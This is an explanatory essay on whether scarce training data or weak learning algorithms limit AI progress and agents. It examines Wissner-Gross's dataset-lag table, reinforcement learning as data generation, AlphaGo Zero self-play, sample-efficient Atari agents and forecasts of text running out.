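# Whether data or algorithms limit the building of AI agents, and what evolution's training signal implies

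## What does it mean for data or algorithms to be the limit?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. For example, an agent fixing a bug in a program reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, sees which fail and edits again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers train the model rather than writing the agent's skills by hand, and training requires data, a learning algorithm and a great deal of computation.

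Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data or the weakness of current algorithms limits AI agents more. The answer affects how soon anyone could build a general agent, one able to do most kinds of work that people do. Collecting data for each occupation takes time and money. A better learning algorithm might improve performance in all occupations at once, but nobody knows when someone will find one.

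### How training works

Training data are everything a system learns from, including web pages, books, recordings of people doing a task, and the experience it gathers by acting. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns those data into a trained model. It includes the model's architecture (how its parts connect) and its training objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down). Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

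The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake, to improve the network's performance. Training repeats this step a vast number of times.

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already includes the next token. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular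 habit of pursuing goals.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The system attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may reflect the preferences of human judges, or it may come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right, for example by running tests on code. The tasks, rules and scoring together make up an environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra compute when the model is in use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

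Sample efficiency, a term used throughout this dispute, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers it as one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). By that measure, people are far ahead of current AI systems.

### Necessary inputs and binding constraints

The limit on training is its binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most while the others stay fixed. Asking which input is necessary is not much use, because training fails if any of them is missing. A bakery with a full storeroom and one small oven needs flour for every loaf, but its binding constraint is the oven, because more flour would not increase its sales.

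The term comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco observed that governments have limited political capital and cannot carry out many reforms at once. They advised governments to look for the constraint whose removal would bring "the biggest bang for the reform buck". An AI developer with a fixed budget and number of researchers has much the same problem.

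The limit can change over time. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue describes an earlier period when developers had effectively unlimited internet text but never enough chips. He thinks that period is over, because only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text exist and good new text is not added to the internet fast enough to keep up with the growth of training runs.

A small calculation makes the relation between data and algorithms clearer. Suppose that a learner with sample efficiency *e* needs *K*/*e* units of data to acquire some skill. A developer who holds *D* units then has enough when

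*e* × *D* ≥ *K*.

Suppose learning a bookkeeping task takes *K* = 1,000 recorded demonstrations with an algorithm of *e* = 1, and the developer has that algorithm but only 500 demonstrations. Doubling the data by buying 500 more demonstrations would close the gap, and so would doubling *e* to 2, which would lower the requirement to 500.

Whether data or algorithms are the limit depends on how much data a given sum of money or a year of research would add, or how far it would raise *e*, and the formula alone does not show this. If demonstrations are cheap and nobody knows how to raise *e*, collecting more data is the better investment. But extra bookkeeping demonstrations help with bookkeeping and perhaps a few similar tasks, while a general improvement in *e* reduces the data needed for every skill the developer cares about.

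The equivalence fails when *D* is zero, because no value of *e* can then make the product reach *K*. Depue writes of this case that no degree of data efficiency can replace data that do not exist. His examples are undocumented procedures and tacit knowledge, the things people in an organisation know how to do but have never written down.

*D* is seldom exactly zero, though, if data on related skills count in part, because learners carry knowledge over from one skill to another. Researchers call this generalisation. Someone who knows bookkeeping and has read the tax rules can often work out an unfamiliar form. A learner that generalises well gets more out of the related data. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) treats weak generalisation and weak sample efficiency as probably intertwined and uses one name for both. Even so, an agent cannot infer some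 facts, such as which supplier a particular clerk must telephone before paying an invoice, and has to observe them or ask.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"We need more data" can describe different problems. Forethought, a research organisation, credits Herbie Bradley with dividing data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

A shortage of quantity means that developers want more data of a kind they already have, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia. The formula works best in this case, because a more efficient learner can make do with the existing articles.

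When data quality is the limit, the data cover the right skills but contain poor examples of them. Adding experts' careful step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would deleting the poor examples, even though that makes the dataset smaller.

Coverage is about skills that the data do not show at all. Forethought's best example is a financial model in a spreadsheet. A developer may have many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one. The data seem to cover the subject well, but they lack the steps an agent has to carry out. This is the shortage closest to the zero in the calculation.

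Data quality causes a different problem, because better data can look like a better algorithm. A researcher who counts only tokens or FLOP will see a model trained on cleaner text reach the same skill with less, and may credit the learning method. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, defines software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* as needing less training compute for the same capability "through better algorithms or data". It adds that the usual name for this, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposes that forecasters treat data as a third term, separate from compute and algorithms.

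### Why reinforcement learning fits on both sides

Even if data and algorithms were listed separately, reinforcement learning, the most important recent advance, would not clearly belong to either. It uses an algorithm and compute to make data, then trains the model on that data.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, put this in mathematical form. Call the record of one attempt at a task τ, the probability that the model produces that attempt π(τ), and its reward R(τ). RL tries to raise J, the average reward over the model's attempts. Now bring in a second distribution, q(τ), which stands for the training data one would like to have. Then

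log J ≥ E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ π),

where E_q means the average over the attempts in q, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from what the model already does.

There are two ways to raise the right-hand side. One is to keep the data fixed and change the model, and the best change is to make the attempts in the data more likely. This is imitation, as in pretraining on text. The other is to keep the model fixed and choose better data, meaning attempts that score well without straying too far from the model's present behaviour. On this view, many RL algorithms alternate between the two. This is a simplification, since some methods also learn directly from failures by making them less likely, but it shows why the contributions of data and algorithms are hard to separate.

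When a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best choice of q is the model's own correct attempts, in the proportions in which the model produces them. If the model solves a problem once in 50 tries, a thousand attempts will yield about 20 correct solutions, none of which a person had to write. If it succeeds once in a million tries, a thousand attempts will almost certainly yield none, and the model will have nothing to learn from.

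This starting condition makes RL depend on the older kind of data. Patel says developers still buy large numbers of expert demonstrations in each field because the model must already have some chance of finding the right answer. Millidge thinks RL began to work on language models partly because their attempts before RL had become good enough to earn some reward.

Writers who agree on these mechanics still disagree about whether RL counts as data or as an algorithm. Patel calls it "a kind of synthetic data generation". Jack Morris, in *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), counts verifiers as a new source of data alongside labelled images, web text and human ratings. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RL with verifiable rewards among algorithmic changes, separately from "data-related improvements". Forethought also treats RL as a new technique, one that kept up the pace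 of progress in 2025 when good internet text was running short. Millidge classifies it both ways in the same essay, calling the switch to RL with verifiers one of the few truly algorithmic improvements with a massive impact and the RL breakthrough "substantially a data breakthrough".

An estimate of the share of progress due to data therefore depends heavily on how its author classifies RL. It is more informative to ask what would have brought an advance sooner, or would bring the next one sooner: better update rules, more compute for attempts, a stronger pretrained model, or more environments. Environments deserve particular attention because someone has to build them. A developer who has no environment for some kind of work lacks coverage of that work, much as they would if they were missing a set of documents.

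Data limits and algorithm limits are especially hard to separate for agents, because acting is itself a way of gathering data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from Leiden University, gives this as one reason to build them. Developers have already used almost the entire internet for pretraining, and agents that interact with the world produce new data for further training.

### The two positions, and why evolution matters

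Patel and Depue argue that AI has improved mainly because developers gave it broader and better training data. Depue concludes that the speed of automation will depend on how fast people can collect data about the economy. In 2016, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that past breakthroughs had depended on datasets becoming available.

On the algorithm side, Forethought holds that better methods keep reducing the data needed to reach the same capability, and that AI systems able to do AI research will probably find methods that need no more examples than a person does.

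Forethought grants that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. Depue allows that someone may discover far more efficient methods, but he considers such fundamental progress slow and unpredictable. In terms of the bookkeeping example, much of their disagreement is about how fast *e* can rise.

Evolution is relevant because people are the best evidence that *e* can be high. The blogger dynomight reports that many people argue running out of text will not matter much, since humans acquire excellent language and reasoning from far less of it. Forethought calls humans a "proof-of-concept" for the same reason.

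A standard objection, which Patel considers and rejects, is that a newborn is not a blank slate because billions of years of evolution came first. If that history counts as training data, then the human *D* is enormous and people may not be especially efficient learners. If evolution instead supplied a way of learning, and each lifetime provides the data, then human efficiency is real, and the open question is how hard such a learner is to find. Natural selection produced one using very little information. It acts only on fitness, an organism's expected number of surviving offspring, which does not show which of an animal's countless actions helped. The success of such a crude search could be a sign that good learning algorithms are easy to find, but the search took billions of years.

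## Did past breakthroughs wait for data or for ideas?

If a shortage of data usually holds AI back, large advances should come soon after the right dataset appears, and the methods behind them may be quite old by then. Alexander Wissner-Gross tested this in a 2016 essay for Edge, using six of the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years. For each, he counted the years since the main algorithm was published and the years since the main dataset became available.

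| Advance | Main algorithm | Its age | Main dataset | Its age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Chess, 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | NegaScout, a way of searching through possible moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 (Google) | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
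| The quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 (IBM's Watson) | Mixture of experts, a way of combining models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| Image recognition, 2014 (Google's GoogLeNet) | Convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| Atari games, 2015 (Google DeepMind) | Q-learning, which estimates from rewards how good each action is | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over fifty games | 2 |
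| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The averages agree with Wissner-Gross's figures of about eighteen years and less than three. The medians are 18.5 and 2.5, so no single extreme case produces the gap. He concluded, with much hedging, that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be in the literature, and that putting datasets first might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

### What the ages measure

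An advance needs a method, data and enough compute, so it can come only after all three are available. If data was repeatedly the last to arrive, it would look like the limiting factor. This is a reasonable way to read history, but the conclusion depends on how one dates each arrival.

Wissner-Gross dates methods and data differently. In five of the six cases, he calls the algorithm behind the advance a "variant" of an older one and dates it from the older one. Convolutional networks go back to 1989, for example, but GoogLeNet's design did not exist until 2014. He dates Watson's documents from their latest update, one year before the contest, although Wikipedia was by then ten years old.

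A worse problem with the speech case is that the breakthrough did not happen in 1994. Wissner-Gross describes it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the *Wall Street Journal* recordings were of people reading aloud, and machines were well behind people even on those. In a test of eighty such sentences, *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) reports that native listeners got 2.6% of the words wrong, while three recognisers averaged 12.6%. Spontaneous speech was much harder. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports a 43% error rate for a leading recogniser on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, against about 4% for human transcribers.

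Machines roughly matched people on that kind of speech about twenty years later. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that Microsoft's system made 5.8% errors on Switchboard calls, where professional transcribers made 5.9%. A second team recruited its own transcribers for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and concluded that machines had not quite reached human accuracy. The data were already old, with Switchboard dating from about 1992 and the larger Fisher collection, which Microsoft also used, from the early 2000s. Replacing the 1994 advance with this one raises the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 6.2 if Switchboard counts as the dataset, or to a little over 4 if Fisher does.

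Such cases are easy to miss when one works backwards from famous successes, because a dataset that nobody could exploit for two decades, or that never led to anything, is unlikely to come to mind.

Datasets also tend to appear when methods are ready for them. Xiong and colleagues describe how American government funding produced a series of increasingly difficult speech collections, from spoken commands with a small vocabulary to newspaper sentences, broadcast news and then telephone calls. Lippmann reports that recognisers' error rate on the early collection of commands fell from roughly 20% to 3.6% in about four years. It would have made little sense to pay for hundreds of hours of telephone calls while machines still struggled with short commands. Google gathered its translation text the same year it used it. When developers order data as they need them, the data will always look recent,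 whether or not progress was waiting for them.

Datasets can also lead to better algorithms by serving as shared tests. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ImageNet was inseparable from the rise of deep learning in the 2010s, with companies competing fiercely for the best score. This supports Wissner-Gross's advice to build datasets, but it means some of ImageNet's benefit came through better algorithms.

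His table omits compute. By the usual rule of thumb, the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years. At that rate, it would have grown about 5,800-fold between 1989 and 2014, and a training run that took a week in 2014 would have taken about 110 years on equally expensive machines in 1989. That would be enough to explain why convolutional networks took 25 years to produce a breakthrough, even if their inventors had had ImageNet from the start.

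### Swapping the data and the method

A more direct test is to ask how the old method would have performed with the new data, and the new method with the old data. The engineers' own records sometimes come close to showing this.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, describes how it looked ahead through an enormous number of positions and scored them using about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file. People designed these features and set most of their weights by hand. The 700,000 games played a smaller part. They supplied an "extended book", which gave a bonus to opening moves that grandmasters had favoured. In ordinary use, this bonus was worth at most half a pawn.

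IBM's team had used the extended book, which drew on a big collection of games, since 1991. Deep Blue already had it when it lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, so the arrival of that data does not explain why the machine won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Between the matches, the engineers more than doubled the number of chess chips and redesigned the scoring of positions. In long searches, the 1997 machine averaged 126 million positions per second, about 180 times the speed of its ancestor Deep Thought in 1988. Campbell and colleagues call the search capacity, the selective search and the scoring function "all critical", and list the extended book among other factors that played a role. Deep Thought's scoring weights were fitted to grandmaster games, but only to 868 of them, according to a note by the programmer who wrote *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*. Without its big game collection, the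 1997 machine would probably have played the openings somewhat worse.

Dropping both chess and the 1994 speech case would widen the gap in the table, to about 21 years versus less than 2. The problem is therefore how to interpret the gap, and Watson is the best example of this because IBM tried something very like the swap.

Before building Watson, IBM had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which ranked among the best of its time. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of PIQUANT on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, with a document collection that contained the answers to more than 90% of them. When it had to answer every clue, it got 13% right. The team had spent only four weeks adapting it, and more work would have helped. But they then spent many months adding published algorithms to the older design, with no significant effect, and eventually replaced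 nearly everything.

The new design, DeepQA, combined more than 100 techniques for generating and checking possible answers. By 2010 it chose to answer 70% of clues and got about 85% of those right. The mixture of experts, the twenty-year-old algorithm Wissner-Gross cites, was one of two inspirations for the step that ranks the answers. Compute also mattered, since an early version took two hours per question on a single processor, and IBM had to spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to cut that to three to five seconds. The method also worked outside *Jeopardy!*, with an adapted DeepQA scoring 67% on questions from an older research contest where PIQUANT had scored below 50%.

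Of the six examples, Google's translation system best supports Wissner-Gross's view. It learned from parallel text, meaning documents paired with their translations (Och, 2005, *The machines do the translating*). A statistical system needs such pairs to learn how one language maps onto another. Most commercial systems at the time relied on rules that linguists wrote by hand (Och, 2006, *Statistical machine translation live*).

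But the 1.8 trillion tokens in the table are mostly ordinary web text, a different kind of data that helps a system choose fluent wording. This text was less clearly decisive. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* added statistics from up to a trillion words of web documents, along with two grammar-based models, to another translation system. Together, these additions raised its score by at most 1.6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. To use so much text with the old method, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) had to build a distributed computing system and devise a new way of estimating the probability of rare phrases, as they describe in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*.

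The breakthrough in image recognition probably needed both more data and a better algorithm. Entrants in the ImageNet competition had the same training images, and *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), a review of the field, found that deep learning was clearly a discontinuous advance over the other algorithms. A deep network trained only on the small labelled collections of earlier decades would have had far too few examples to learn a thousand categories.

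The Atari case hardly fits the scheme. The games went on sale in the 1970s and 1980s, and software that let a learning program play them, which is an environment, appeared in 2013. DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep network that could process the screen images. The environment and this combination were both recent, so the two-year lag doesn't show which of them had been the limit.

The lag comparison shows that publishing a good idea was not enough. None of the six advances depended on a basic principle discovered only a year or two earlier, and precursors of all six had been published by 1995. The comparison cannot show how much sooner an advance would have come if someone had built the dataset earlier, because that also depends on compute and on how long people needed to get the method working. The hoped-for tenfold speed-up seems to come from dividing one average lag by the other,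 but that ratio compares waiting times and doesn't measure how fast progress could go.

### New data sources and old mathematics

Wissner-Gross also forecast that, with the right training data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to write long compositions at a human level, complete standardised exams or pass the Turing test within a few years. Language models now do these things, and training them required web text. But their developers also used the transformer, an architecture Google published in 2017, and much more compute.

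In his 2025 essay, reprinted by Freethink, Jack Morris matches breakthroughs in AI to sources of data. He pairs ImageNet with deep neural networks, which took off in 2012 with a model called AlexNet; web text with transformers; human ratings with learning from human feedback, which he dates to 2022; and verifiers with the reasoning models of 2024. He traces the mathematics back much further, with the pretraining objective coming from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning from policy-gradient methods, which date from 1992 and adjust a model directly towards actions that scored well. He expects the next breakthrough to come from another untapped source of data, perhaps video or robots.

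His own account gives methods a larger role than his conclusion does. He writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet, but there was plenty of internet text before transformers appeared in 2017. For Google's translation work in 2007, Brants and colleagues trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, several times the roughly 300 billion that OpenAI used for GPT-3, the 2020 model that made large language models famous. Their model was an *n*-gram model, essentially a table of how often each short run of words occurs, with up to 300 billion entries. It was good for translation, but a table of counts is little help with a run of words it doesn't contain. Even with that much data, the older method didn't produce a general-purpose writer or question-answerer. Compute was also a limit, since nobody in 2007 could have trained GPT-3 at a tolerable price.

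Morris would reply that some other architecture could have done the transformer's job. He mentions two candidates, one of which is the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that reads text in order and carries a memory along. The evidence is against him on the LSTM. *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) notes that recurrent models had not gained as much from extra data or compute as transformers had, and that the gap remained when researchers trained them with the transformers' recipe.

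The other candidate is the state-space model, which also carries information forward through a text but is much quicker to train than an LSTM. Morris cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted such a model until it did about as well as a transformer on the same data. He takes this as a hint that there is a limit to what a model can learn from a dataset. This appears to be the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who compared their model, BiGS, with BERT, a transformer from Google. They matched the models for size and amount of training and scored them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They also tested intermediate designs. In the table, "attention" is the transformer's mechanism for relating each word to every other, and "gating" lets one signal in the network scale another.

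| Design | GLUE average after 11 billion tokens | After 29 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (attention, standard layout) | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| State-space layers, standard layout | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Attention, gated layout | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| BiGS (state-space layers, gated layout) | 83.3 | 84.8 |

BERT and BiGS tie, as Morris says. But simply replacing attention with state-space layers, without gating, lowered the score by about six points. After 29 billion tokens, the ungated model still scored lower than BiGS had after 11 billion. So the dataset may set a ceiling, but getting near it took a good design. The ungated model also filled in missing words about as well as BiGS during pretraining but did worse on the tests, so two models can fit the same text equally well and still differ in ability.

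A learner can become more accurate than the people who labelled its data, because errors that vary at random partly cancel out over many examples. Microsoft trained its speech system mostly on quick, cheap transcripts. People who transcribe similar calls that way disagree on about 9.6% of the words, but the system's error rate was 5.8%.

James Betker (2023) gives the strongest version of the data view in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he wrote that nearly all of them, given enough weights and training time, end up at the same point if they learn from the same dataset. Image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. He concluded that architecture, settings and optimiser do not determine how a model behaves, and matter only for getting compute to the data efficiently.

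Betker gives no measurements, so it is hard to know how close "the same" was. The ungated state-space model looks like a counterexample, although he could answer that it had not trained for long enough, and its deficit did shrink from 6.1 points to 5.0 with the longer run. His conditions about weights and time also matter in practice, because a developer with a fixed budget may never reach the point where the architectures perform the same. Until then, the better algorithm gives the better model.

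Betker's observation has a more basic limit, because he was comparing generative models that all have the same goal of reproducing the patterns in their training data. It is not very surprising that models that imitate the same data well come to resemble one another. The observation gives much less reason to expect this of a learner with a different objective, such as one that improves by playing against itself or by checking its answers with a verifier. If the observation held for every possible learner, all methods would get the same amount out of a given dataset, and nobody could improve sample efficiency.

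## Have better methods made up for scarce data?

The board game Go is the clearest example of a method replacing human data. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can check every line of play. DeepMind built a champion program that learned from people's games, and then a much stronger one that trained without them.

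### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first program, AlphaGo. The team trained a neural network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it got 57% right. They then improved the network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier copies of itself.

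AlphaGo also needed a network to judge who was winning, and the human games were not enough to train it. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so 30 million positions from these games hold much less information about winning than 30 million independent positions would. The network memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

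*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned only from games against itself, a method called self-play. Its single network starts with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before each move, the program looks ahead by trying out 1,600 continuations. It mostly tries moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. The share of continuations that went to each move gives new probabilities, *q*. These usually favour better moves than the network's first guess, because they benefit from looking ahead.

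The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules settle the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − q · log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is small when the network predicted the winner, and −q · log p is small when its first guess agrees with the search. The last term keeps the weights from growing large, which discourages memorising. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the next games are better training data. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this alternation between improving the data and imitating them.

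DeepMind soon made a more general version, AlphaZero. It used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and trained a separate network for each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
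| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were leading programs that, like Deep Blue, scored positions with hand-designed features. AlphaZero used no such features and examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

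AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent in the table because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it kept some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which suggests that starting from human games did not help in the end and may have done harm. The team also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games alone. That copy predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, and at first it also played better, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day of training.

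In another experiment the team trained four networks, differing only in architecture, on the same set of self-play games. They rated the resulting players on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A newer type of network, in which signals can skip layers, added over 600 points, enough to win about 97% of games. Using one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions added roughly 600 more, partly because it ran faster. These results count against Betker's view that architecture hardly matters once the dataset is settled.

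David Silver, who led the project, concluded in Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* that "algorithms matter much more" than big data or massive computation. He was right about human data, but the programs still needed an enormous number of games. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play AlphaZero's 21 million. DeepMind generated them in 34 hours on 5,000 specialised chips. In the formula *e* × *D* ≥ *K*, self-play mostly raised *D*, the amount of data, and it used compute to do so.

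### Atari games in two hours

A robot or a hospital cannot produce experience as fast as a Go program can. Researchers therefore also test how much a system learns from a small, fixed amount of play. The usual test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, put this at 111 minutes of play, about as long as a professional tester practised before setting the human scores. Researchers then scale each result as

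(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so that random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%.

The table compares DeepMind's 2015 system, DQN, with systems that had only two hours of play per game. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) puts at 38.5 days of non-stop play. The DQN figures come from Ye and colleagues, and the rest come from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), in which Wang, Liu and colleagues compare their own system with others.

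| System | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 38.5 days | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe (2019) | 2 hours | 44% | 14% |
| MuZero (2020) | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 195% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero therefore did about as well as DQN while using one five-hundredth of the data. It did so by learning its own simulator of each game. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called the state. A second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The program can then look ahead much as AlphaGo Zero does, but it uses its own predictions, so looking ahead doesn't use up any of its 100,000 actions.

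MuZero already worked this way, and it played very well with plentiful data. Under the two-hour limit it learned a poor simulator, because its only feedback was rewards, which are single numbers and often zero, and rough estimates of good moves and positions. Ye and colleagues gave EfficientZero much more feedback. After each action, the algorithm compares the predicted next state with the state computed from the screen that actually followed, which gives at least a few hundred numbers per step, whether or not the player scored.

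EfficientZero also replaced predictions of the exact moment of each reward with predictions of the total reward over the next several steps. In the table-tennis game Pong, anyone can see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but it is hard to say on which frame the point will be scored. Finally, EfficientZero uses its current simulator to reassess old experience, because what a beginner achieved from some position in the first minutes of training is a bad guide to what the improved player could achieve from there.

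BBF, the system in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, gets its efficiency mainly from reusing data and does not plan with a simulator. Like DQN, it stores its experience and trains on random samples of it, but DQN updated its weights once every four actions, and BBF updates them eight times per action, or 32 times as often. Such heavy reuse usually makes the network fit its earliest experiences too closely and then learn badly from later ones. BBF avoids this by partly resetting the network every 40,000 updates. It returns the final layers to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway there, but keeps the stored experience, so the network can relearn from all of it.

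These resets and several smaller changes let Schwarzer and colleagues use a much bigger network. Simply enlarging an older agent's network had made its performance collapse. BBF takes about ten hours on half of a powerful graphics processor to learn from its 111 minutes of play, so here too extra compute makes up for scarce data. To check whether they had merely tuned BBF to the 26 games, the team tested it on 29 other, harder Atari games, where it still roughly matched DQN using one five-hundredth of the data.

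Results vary widely between games, which the averages hide. By the figures in Wang and colleagues' comparison, EfficientZero V2 beats the human tester in 15 of the 26 games. It scores about 1,380% in Breakout but 0.1% in Private Eye, and in Freeway it does no better than random play. Private Eye and Freeway both give points rarely, and a system that never happens to score has little to learn from, however often it goes over its experience. A language model faces the same difficulty when all its attempts at a problem fail.

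Progress on the test has slowed recently. EfficientZero V2 still held the record in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Researchers now often report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of results, because a few huge scores don't distort it. On that measure, where 1 is human level, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives 0.96 for an improved BBF and 0.84 for a new run of the original. But *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists the original at 1.045, so the two figures for the original differ by more than the size of the improvement.

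The methods do work outside Atari. Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on 66 tasks, 40 of them involving simulated machines and robots, allowing at most 200,000 interactions on each. It outperformed DreamerV3, a well-known general-purpose system, on 50 of the 66.

### When text began to run out

Developers of language models also knew that they might run short of data. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that training sets would be as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The later dates partly reflect better methods. By 2024, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and papers as training data, and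 that training on the same text several times could improve models.

Villalobos and colleagues warned in 2022 that growth might slow unless training became much more data-efficient or developers found new sources of data, though they did not predict that AI would stop improving. Forethought thinks the gains from bigger pretraining runs are already somewhat smaller, and that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more text, even though reinforcement learning with verifiers kept up the overall pace.

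A single training step shows how such reinforcement learning works. Suppose a mathematics problem has a known answer, and the model solves it about once in eight tries. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 to the two correct attempts and 0 to the other 14. The average reward is 0.125. The algorithm subtracts this from each reward, which leaves +0.875 for each correct attempt and −0.125 for each wrong one. It then changes the weights in the direction

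Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(τᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt τᵢ, R̄ is the average, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction that makes that attempt more likely. Correct attempts become a little more probable and wrong ones a little less. The process then repeats with other problems, many thousands of times.

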